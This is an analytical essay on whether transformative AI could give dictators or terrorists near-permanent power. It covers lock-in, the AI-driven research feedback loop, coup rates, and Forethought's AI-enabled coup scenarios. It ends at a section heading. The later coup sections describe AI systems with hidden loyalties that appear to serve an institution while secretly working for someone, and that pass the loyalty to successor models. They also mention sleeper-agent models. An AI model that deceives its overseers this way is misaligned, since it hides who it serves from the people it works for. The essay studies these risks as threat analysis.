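# Could transformative AI give authoritarian rulers or terrorists near-permanent power?

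## The claim and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some philosophers, grant-makers and AI developers worry that it could give a dictator permanent control or let a small group do irreparable damage. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, put both worries into one short argument while explaining why the organisation would prioritise the risks of advanced AI.

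### Karnofsky's argument

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that AI could transform the world by enabling or speeding up one or more enormously powerful technologies. In the wrong hands, such a technology could become a tool of "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions". He thought the potential damage was nearly limitless if AI sufficiently accelerated a powerful enough technology, and could include "long-lasting or even permanent effects on the ...". He called this class of danger misuse risk.

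Karnofsky wrote only about what could happen and put no probability on it. He named no particular technology in the passage and did not explain how anyone would keep power once they had it. He thought the risks did not apply to the AI systems of 2016, and he expected the effects of further progress to be mostly good. He also warned against letting misuse scenarios dominate thinking about AI any more than they should for other powerful technologies. But he thought it was worth asking whether anyone could lay the groundwork early for avoiding them.

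Karnofsky distinguished misuse, in which people with bad aims use AI that follows their orders, from accidents, in which an AI system does harm that its makers never intended. An AI system seizing power for itself would count as an accident.

### Two kinds of AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added a more detailed definition of transformative AI, which any of three developments would satisfy:

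- AI systems could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.
- AI systems could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built on AI could itself drive such a transition.

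Surveillance is the use of AI that matters most for dictatorship, because it requires neither an AI scientist nor a machine with general abilities. Karnofsky gave the example of AI that reduces the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data. He left open whether such AI would count as transformative.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more demanding idea than transformative AI. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The difference matters because a ruler might seize power with AI that falls well short of AGI, whereas the paper assumes AGI when it argues that an institution could keep its aims for millions of years. The paper considers it plausible that weaker AI would be enough, but its argument does not depend on this. Evidence that existing AI helps rulers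 is therefore only weak evidence that AI could make their power near-permanent.

### Authoritarian and totalitarian regimes

An authoritarian regime, or autocracy, is a government whose rulers cannot lose power through free and fair elections. Our World in Data, a research website, uses a classification from the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world. It divides autocracies into closed ones and electoral ones, which hold elections that are not free and fair. The institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) put half of the world's people in autocracies in 2005. Its newest estimate, as Democracy Without Borders reports it, is 74 percent, or around 6 billion people. The institute counts India and Indonesia as autocracies, along with China and Pakistan. These figures measure how many people live under rulers they cannot reliably vote out, not how many of those rulers want to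 control everything or rule forever.

A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that tries to control nearly all of its subjects' public and private life. It does this through mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an official ideology, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Stable totalitarianism is a regime of this kind that lasts for many centuries, or for ever.

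Near-permanent power is a broader idea than stable totalitarianism, because a regime that looks mild could still be impossible to remove. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a dictatorship after AGI might not need totalitarian methods. Most of its population would probably be AI systems, which the regime could design to support it, and a ruler has no reason to spy on subjects who are certain never to rebel.

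### Two definitions of lock-in

Writers on the subject use "lock-in" for the moment when some part of the future stops being open, but they disagree about what that means.

The philosopher Toby Ord says lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". Finnveden and his two co-authors quote this definition but object that a change is possible or impossible only for someone, so the definition can be applied only after deciding whose options count. Suppose a dictator commands an army of machines that obeys every order. The subjects cannot change the regime, and the dictator could abolish it tomorrow but never will. Ord's definition doesn't make clear whether this is lock-in, and it is even harder to apply if the dictator hands over to AI systems built to dislike certain changes. MacAskill similarly objects that a definition based on being unable to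 escape leaves out cases in which rulers could change their society but won't, which he regards as some of the central ones.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by prediction instead. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if two things hold:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after it, a much smaller set of outcomes has more than a trivial probability.

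The probability here is the forecast of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still has to treat things like the weather as random. The imagined dictatorship is locked in if this observer would confidently expect it to last, whether or not the dictator has the power to end it. We can therefore say without contradiction that a regime has a 50 percent chance of being very stable, because the 50 percent expresses our own uncertainty about whether the observer would expect it to last.

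Their definition is the more useful one for questions about rulers. But they concede that it does not distinguish a rash decision to make one person's current best guess permanent from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and could still change its mind. It is also imprecise, since "notable" and "much smaller" are matters of degree.

Lock-in also covers events that preserve no regime, such as human extinction. MacAskill suggests that the outcome of a contest between the United States and China for world dominance after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might also be a lock-in event, even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically. An argument that AI will cause lock-in therefore does not show that AI will keep a dictator, or a dictator's party, in power. Showing that requires a narrower claim about who rules or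 whose aims the rulers serve.

Lock-in can be bad or good. A society might lock in basic human rights, for example. *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions by Formation Research, describes Ord's division of the bad cases into three kinds. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes a world that everyone else rejects. In an undesired dystopia, people do not want their world but cannot coordinate to change it. In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have, though it falls far short of what they could have achieved. A dictatorship would normally begin as an enforced dystopia, but it could become a desired one if the ruler could design the next generation's wishes.

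### How long is "near-permanent"?

The time spans worth considering in this literature range from the rest of a ruler's life to billions of years. According to 80,000 Hours, the Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, the Kim family had ruled North Korea for 76 when the profile appeared, and no oppressive regime has entrenched itself in unchanging form for more than a century or so. In a passage on Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks about a world totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years or more. Finnveden and his co-authors use "global value lock-in" only for cases that last at least millions of years, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much narrower range than before. Karnofsky later wrote of rulers and ideologies fixed in place "plausibly for billions of years" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, where he named lock-in as one of the weakest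 parts of his own case.

These claims depend on different conditions. A dictator who rules for life has to survive rivals and rebels, while a regime that rules for centuries has to pass its aims intact to whoever or whatever succeeds the founder. Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long by giving up growth and invention. Over billions or trillions of years, it would have to leave the Earth and might meet an alien civilisation. History offers evidence about decades and some about centuries, but claims about longer periods rest on argument alone. It is reasonable to take "near-permanent" to mean at least several centuries, which is longer than any totalitarian regime has lasted and long enough that no one alive today would see it end.

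### The steps of the argument

Karnofsky's passage gives the beginning and the end of a chain of reasoning and leaves out most of the middle. With the missing steps put in, it runs:

1. AI makes possible, or greatly speeds up, very powerful technologies.
2. A person or group with bad aims gets hold of them.
3. That actor uses them to seize power or to cause mass destruction.
4. The usual correctives fail. For a regime these are foreign enemies, rebellion, the leader's death and social change. For a disaster they are the survivors' efforts to contain it and rebuild.
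5. The result lasts for a very long time, or for ever.

The conclusion holds only if every step happens. For example, someone could use AI to take over a country but lose it to a neighbour ten years later, or a terrorist group could kill a great many people in a world that then recovered. The chain cannot be more probable than its least probable step. 80,000 Hours give the number of unlikely steps as their reason for ranking stable totalitarianism below their most pressing problems.

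Two things make the claim more plausible. First, the steps are not independent, because a lead in AI large enough to conquer the world would also remove the foreign enemies who might later have overthrown the conqueror. Second, existing dictators, such as the leaders of a one-party state, have already seized power, so AI matters for them mainly if it disables the correctives.

### Where rulers and terrorists part ways

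Karnofsky groups authoritarians with terrorists, which fits as far as the second premise, since both need access to the technology. After that, their paths have little in common. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the clearest account of the difference in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks the reader to imagine that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears around 2027, made up of some 50 million AI minds, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He then supposes that they work like mercenaries for whoever gives the orders.

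One danger is misuse for destruction, in which terrorists or disturbed individuals could use a few highly capable AI systems to do far more harm than they could alone. Amodei argues that people with the skill to build a biological weapon rarely want to use one, and that most people who might want to use one don't have the skill, which AI could supply.

The other danger is misuse for seizing power. A dictator or company that built and controls the whole country of geniuses might use it to dominate everyone else. Amodei thinks this deserves more worry, "likely substantially more so". He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among the possible culprits, followed by democracies that compete in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies, the industry he works in. The "bad actor" in the second premise may therefore be someone who had the technology from the start.

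A would-be conqueror needs a lead in AI over every rival, and Amodei accepts that comparably powerful AI in other hands could provide a defence. He adds that a balance between great powers might still leave each free to crush its own people. A terrorist doesn't need a lead, because one successful attack is enough, however well armed the other side is.

Permanence also comes about differently for terrorists and rulers. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three ways humanity could permanently lose its future: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia. Terrorists would have to cause extinction or collapse. The damage would then last without further effort from them, but they would hold almost no power. A ruler would have to create a dystopia, in which civilisation survives, and somebody or something would have to keep maintaining it.

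Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a disaster catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential when humanity can never regain its full potential. A terrorist attack that killed several million people would be worse than any in history but would meet neither definition. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, similarly distinguishes the instability caused by weapons in the hands of rogue actors from the excessive stability of totalitarianism.

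The label "misuse" does not always cover both dangers. Grey and Segerie use it for deliberate harm such as biological attacks, but put the concentration of power under "systemic" risks, which come from AI's effects on society as a whole. A low estimate of "misuse risk" may therefore exclude the risk of dictatorship.

### Who holds the worry now

In 2016 Karnofsky saw fairly little overlap between the people who worked on such risks and mainstream AI researchers. Since then, people at the companies that build the most capable systems have also raised the concern. Amodei warns of a totalitarian state that people cannot escape. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay written in a personal capacity in July 2026, an OpenAI researcher included both a catastrophic attack and a slide into authoritarian rule among the ways AI could go badly wrong. The essay singles out the concentration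 of power as a particular concern, but the researcher guesses that a bad outcome would most likely come from many causes at once rather than from a single seizure of power or attack.

Among philosophers, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that very rapid AI progress could let regimes entrench themselves and last an extremely long time. Ord described "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books.

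These people did not all reach the idea separately. In 2016, Amodei was one of the three technical advisers Karnofsky relied on most to judge how soon transformative AI might arrive. Riedel wrote his early notes on lock-in while working at Open Philanthropy, and MacAskill's account of how AGI could preserve a regime's aims is largely a summary of the paper Riedel wrote with Finnveden and Shulman. Their agreement shows that people close to the technology take the argument seriously, but it does not count as several independent confirmations that it is right.

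## How AI could speed up dangerous technologies and who would get them first

The argument's first premise is that AI could greatly speed up the development of powerful technologies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can substitute for human researchers, the world would more likely than not make a century of technological progress in under ten years. They reason that AI would first speed up AI research, and that the much better AI this produces would then speed up research on nearly everything else, including weapons.

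### The feedback loop

Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that AI's research effort, measured by how many people it would take to do the same work, was growing at least 25-fold a year. They multiplied the growth in computing power for running AI models, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth in the number of equally capable copies that a given amount of computing power could run, about tenfold a year. If AI matched human research effort worldwide and kept growing at that rate, it would account for about 96 percent of the combined total a year later.

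AI could also speed up its own improvement. In a "software feedback loop", AI systems discover better algorithms, which make the systems better at discovering further algorithms, all on the same chips. Progress keeps accelerating only if every doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. Otherwise it slows down. The first successful office photocopier surely helped Xerox's staff develop the next one, but photocopiers did not improve explosively. Studies of several kinds of software suggest that the returns are generally high enough, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance of an accelerating loop. Progress would have to level off eventually, but perhaps not soon, because there may be a lot of room for improvement. By their rough estimate, language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than humans.

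To work out what so much research effort would achieve, they use an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β, which they set at 2.4, accounts for discoveries becoming harder as the easy ones run out. For technology to advance ten times as fast for a decade, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is about 10. It must then grow 40 percent a year to offset the increasing difficulty, for a total increase of about 620-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches the human total, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. That is enough for more than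 three centuries of progress at the usual pace.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time for experiments, which the equation leaves out. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for these by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, still far less than in their conservative scenario. But the result depends heavily on the form of the equation. In a footnote that credits the economist Phil Trammell, they consider a world in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work because many experiments must be done in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under those assumptions.

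AI would speed up research most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. Tools for breaking into computers should come early because they are software. Engineered pathogens would still need laboratory work, while drone armies and larger nuclear arsenals would need factories.

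MacAskill and Moorhouse think that robots able to build more robots and factories could loosen that last limit and double industrial output every few years or even months. They calculate that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so somebody might build such a force quickly and in secret. They also warn that authoritarian countries might win an industrial race because they may be more willing to reinvest their output and ignore environmental rules.

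### How much AI research AI already does

Measurements from 2026 show that AI is speeding up AI research, although people still direct it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that, by figures Anthropic published in September, its AI model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company acknowledged that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

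METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating the speed of AI development at Anthropic. It found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this number very uncertain. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

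METR's estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful AI has become. Outsiders also have to trust METR's judgement because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

OpenAI's pretraining losses also point to faster progress. During pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed that the loss had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. The fall accelerated steeply in 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026).

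OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to AI automation, The Free Press Journal reports. Comparison with the earlier period also makes the acceleration look larger. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. He adds that Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

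Other data from OpenAI show that AI is still far from doing research alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such records to argue that AI's abilities in real work lag far behind forecasts based on benchmarks, and that the gap is widening.

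The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the feedback loop, in which AI roughly doubles the speed of AI research at one leading company. It does not show that each improvement will lead to a larger one. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

### When a lead becomes decisive

A head start matters more when AI is improving faster. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader L months later, and capability doubles every d months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a six-month lag, the leader's capability is about 1.4 times the rival's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times if it doubles every month.

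| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage over a rival 3 months behind | Leader's advantage over a rival 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 5.5 months | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

The two middle rows use measured rates of growth in the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by the non-profit behind Firefox, estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's figures, puts the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months. Doubling every month would require a far stronger feedback loop than METR found at Anthropic.

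Under steady exponential growth, the leader's relative advantage stays the same if the lag does. If growth is faster than exponential, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the same lag contains more and more doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two economies whose size follows the formula e^(t²), with one of them one unit of time ahead. The ratio between them is e^(2t+1), which is about 20 when t is 1 and about 150 when t is 2. The economy behind grows exactly as the leader did, but keeps falling further behind in relative terms.

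A lead in AI is not decisive in itself. An AI system that can handle tasks twice as long does not make an army twice as strong, and the leader has to turn better AI into usable weapons before the rival catches up. This favours cyberattacks, which need no factory. The lead could also disappear, because a rival who keeps improving would eventually reach the point where the leader's feedback loop levelled off. A lead of a few months would therefore be enough for permanent dominance only if the leader could use it to do something that nobody could later undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leader could secure rare minerals or the best sites for generating power before others recognised their value. It could also disarm its rivals.

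### How quickly rivals catch up

The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is one measure of how fast AI capabilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates each leading open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight models released since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind when they came out, so the closed models' lead has not grown.

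Other estimates are similar. Mozilla puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones, and it cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. At the doubling time Mozilla uses, a 4.4-month gap leaves closed models 1.74 times ahead. Mozilla also calculates that open-weight models are improving faster than closed ones. However, it campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

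With lags this short and growth at the measured rates, the leader's advantage is too small to make conquest look easy. But the comparisons cover only publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and METR found that the acceleration at Anthropic came from models the company had not released. Companies also keep their methods secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report partly on the grounds that the details could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). The lag behind the best existing AI is therefore longer than the published figures, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

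A model's parameters are also much more useful to people who have the hardware to run it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. A government with datacentres could run many copies, but a small terrorist group would have to rent access or use a weaker model. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used.

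### A discovery that two companies made separately

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The companies told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

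For a time, two companies and one government knew about weaknesses that any intelligence service would want to know about. Anyone able to turn them into a practical attack might gain a great deal by keeping quiet. The discovery shows how a lead in AI can produce a sudden and secret advantage in another field, as one would expect if the argument about the feedback loop is right.

Yet neither company had the knowledge to itself. Both were testing advanced models, and a third developer might have found the same thing soon afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. It is hard to judge how reassuring this is, because the companies did not publish exact dates and their discoveries could have been days or months apart. Both companies also operate under the same government, so their finding the same weakness is much weaker evidence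 of a balance between hostile powers than if an American and a Chinese company had found it.

A defence already existed, but few had finished adopting it. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several more years to move their systems to the new standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency has urged owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up too, as ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* (2026) reports. An attacker who had made the discovery first could have exploited that delay.

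### Who might misuse a lead

Amodei ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because it scores highly on all three. China is second only to the United States in AI, and its autocratic government already uses AI for surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs.

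Democracies come second. Amodei wants them to have AI weapons so that they can resist autocracies, but he fears that weapons needing very few operators would let a government evade the safeguards that stop it from turning its forces on its own people. Undemocratic countries with large datacentres come third. They could seize the machines and run advanced models on them, but could not develop better ones. AI companies come last. They have the models, the datacentres and the expertise, and some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or highly suspicious.

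These actors would get a new capability in a different order. AI companies would get it first, and the cryptography case suggests that the American government would hear of it soon afterwards. Amodei says China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and he wants to preserve that gap through export controls. The Chinese government would therefore have to overcome a disadvantage before it could dominate the world, but it could tighten its hold on China without being ahead of anyone.

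Amodei also has an interest in the ranking, since he runs one of the companies he places last and competes with Chinese developers. He admits that it is awkward for him to discuss the danger from AI companies. Anyone who thinks early access matters more than a record of repression would rank the companies and the American government higher.

### Would nuclear deterrence hold?

A country facing conquest by an army of AI-controlled drones could threaten to respond with nuclear weapons, but Amodei doubts that this would always protect it. Powerful AI might find ways to locate and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or hack the satellites that detect launches. An aggressor could also take over a country gradually through surveillance and propaganda, so that there was no obvious moment for retaliation. Or it could attack with drones despite the threat, betting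 that the government would hesitate to start a nuclear war in response.

Calling the defender's bluff is the most realistic of these three scenarios, because it doesn't require a way to disable nuclear weapons. Its success would depend on what the defender believed it was about to lose. Disarming a large nuclear power would require technology that nobody is known to have, and the attacker would have to disable almost every weapon at once without a full rehearsal. A single surviving submarine could destroy several cities, so even a ruler with brilliant AI advisers might refuse the gamble. Gradual takeover seems more plausible in a small, open country than in a nuclear power that controls its own networks and watches for interference.

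Amodei accepts that deterrence might survive, and he urges nuclear-armed democracies to make their arsenals more secure. Because the stakes are high and nobody knows what powerful AI will be able to do, he thinks it unwise to rely on deterrence alone. That is a good reason to prepare for deterrence to fail, but it doesn't show how likely failure is.

Nuclear weapons might also stop a would-be world ruler in a much worse way, if another country uses them first. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country that expects a rival to develop an effective missile defence has a reason to strike before it loses the ability to retaliate. The same reasoning could apply to a country that sees its rival pulling ahead in AI. Others might act before the lead became decisive, which would make world domination harder to achieve, but the attempt could cause a nuclear war.

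### Would other defences keep pace?

Governments could also use AI to defend against AI, with drones to counter drones and better cyberdefence to counter better cyberattacks. Amodei thinks only comparably powerful AI could provide such a defence, so the objection depends on a balance of power in AI. He fears that the feedback loop could destroy this balance by letting the leader extend its lead with each generation of AI.

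At the measured rates of growth, this fear looks premature. A rival three to six months behind would face an opponent roughly 1.5 to 3.3 times as capable, and could offset some of that gap with more computing power or a larger army. If capability doubled every month, the opponent would be 8 to 64 times as capable. Amodei and those who trust countermeasures therefore disagree mainly about how strong the feedback loop will become, and a doubling of research speed at one company does not settle that.

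Amodei also goes too far in saying that only comparable AI can provide a defence. The post-quantum standards existed before OpenAI and Anthropic announced their discoveries, and the weaknesses they found do not affect those standards. A defender who prepares early enough does not always need AI as capable as the attacker's. But preparation works only against attacks that somebody has foreseen, and some weapons favour the attacker even when they are foreseen. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a swarm of drones currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against.

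## Whether a ruler could replace human supporters with obedient machines

Every ruler needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. Soldiers may decline to fire on a crowd, and officials may leak a plan or quietly fail to act on it. Gunitsky (2026) points out in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that capable subordinates are also dangerous, because the general who wins wars is also best placed to stage a coup. Dictators have therefore usually preferred loyal people to able ones, and their states have been badly governed as a result. AI that did the work well and obeyed one person would spare a ruler from choosing between loyalty and ability.

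### How often coups succeed

The political scientists Powell and Thyne define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the head of government. They count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days.

About half of all coup attempts succeed. *Coups and regimes*, a dissertation that draws on Powell and Thyne's work, lists 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* records 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026, a success rate of 54 percent. It also lists 281 conspiracies. Plotters presumably go ahead mainly when they expect to win, so a randomly chosen plot would be less likely to succeed than these rates suggest.

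Africa has had 220 coup attempts since 1950, about 45 percent of the world's total, and 109 of them succeeded, according to Africa in Fact's *Why coups persist in Africa*. Success rates vary widely between countries. Haiti and Venezuela have each had 13 attempts, but nine succeeded in Haiti and none in Venezuela. Attempts are also rare, with 491 worldwide over more than 12,000 country-years, or about one per country every 25 years.

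These figures measure how often people seize power and hold it for a week, which is weak evidence that they can keep it. They also come mostly from countries with weak institutions. Coup attempts are rare in established democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Where soldiers are less sure of each other's loyalty, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, if they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A plotter with machines might therefore need to replace only a small part of an army.

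### Three ways AI could make supporters unnecessary

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest account of the danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when they wrote. They argue that it would add three new risk factors for coups, even in stable democracies. The AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) presents such coups as a danger that could be comparable in importance to AI that pursues its own aims.

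**Open loyalty to a leader.** Institutions might replace their staff with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge, even if nobody is planning a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and has a legitimate reason to want military robots to follow orders. Suppose the designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority. If the army deploys them anyway under pressure from a foreign rival, the robots will follow illegal orders in some situations.

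Writing better rules is difficult because the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, when a court and a president may each insist that the other is acting illegally. Human soldiers don't all agree on whom to obey, which makes it hard for anyone to command the whole army. But thousands of robots running the same AI system might all make the same choice.

Loyal machines would also weaken civilians, whose strikes and civil disobedience work because the economy and the government need their labor. Davidson and his co-authors compare the likely result to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable because they do not depend on taxing their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might similarly have less reason to care whether its people prospered.

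An AI system could have a **hidden loyalty**, appearing to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, although an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try to instill such a loyalty. The danger grows when AI systems help build their successors, because each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next. A system with a hidden loyalty might eventually help design weapons for the army, long after the stage when an inspector could most easily have found the problem.

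Researchers have built "sleeper agents", experimental models that conceal an aim until they can act on it. But in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover, and training a model to deceive took a lot of technical work. An executive who wanted to corrupt a major AI system would have needed help from colleagues, any of whom might have reported it. The risk grows once AI does those colleagues' work. At Anthropic, people still led most research and development in August 2026, so many of them might have noticed something wrong, but Claude's share of the work was rising quickly.

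Methods for detecting hidden loyalties should improve too, and Davidson and his co-authors do not assume that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one. They worry more that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or will not have enough access to the model and its training data.

A small group could also gain a decisive advantage if it alone controlled the most capable AI systems, even without placing AI in the army or government. Forethought expects rising costs, faster AI progress and government centralisation to reduce the number of leading developers. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind public closed ones, which does not yet suggest such a concentration, but this comparison leaves out the models that companies keep to themselves.

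Concentration of power within a company may be the greater danger. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use of the best models, citing productivity, and a head of state could do the same, citing national security. As AI takes over research, fewer employees need access, and fewer people know what the models can do. Leaders of AI companies sometimes share such knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, promptly told the American government when they found the weaknesses in internet cryptography. But researchers testing models made those discoveries, and a company with no human researchers would have fewer people to insist on disclosure.

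Each risk factor makes the others worse. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army, or use it to hide a loyalty in other AI systems that weaker AI could not find. Systems with a hidden loyalty could perform badly for everyone except the person they secretly serve, giving that person exclusive access to their full abilities.

### A head of state seizes the army's robots

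In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president takes power in six steps:

1. The government brings all advanced AI development under its control for reasons of national security.
2. It restricts the most dangerous capabilities, but the president and a few senior officials keep exclusive access to the best hacking tools.
3. The army replaces more and more of its soldiers with robots controlled by AI.
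4. The legislature opposes the president's plans.
5. The president uses the hacking tools to break into many military systems at once, disables some of them and uses the others to impose martial law.
6. With the army in disarray, the president dissolves the legislature and takes sole power.

The first four steps could all be legal, and a government could have honest reasons for each of the first three. Opponents would therefore have trouble agreeing that a coup was under way until the robots had acted.

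The fifth step is also the hardest, because the president has to take over enough of the army at once, without a rehearsal, while human officers may still be able to cut off communications or switch machines off. The scenario is more plausible if a single AI project has designed most of the army's systems, since they might then share the same flaws. Buying from several independent developers would make the attack harder. If the robots already obeyed the president, hacking them would be unnecessary.

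Davidson and his co-authors also describe a slower path that needs no robots. In their scenario, a president with exclusive access to AI uses it to win landslide elections, prosecutes opponents selectively and secretly stages a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure. The president blames a foreign power, declares an emergency and eventually replaces the legislature. Elected leaders have dismantled democracies in similar ways before, but here AI supplies better strategy and more staff. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack people to enforce them, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit. The plan's weak point is that AI must persuade a large majority while the opposition, the courts and the press are still free to respond.

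### A company leader builds an army

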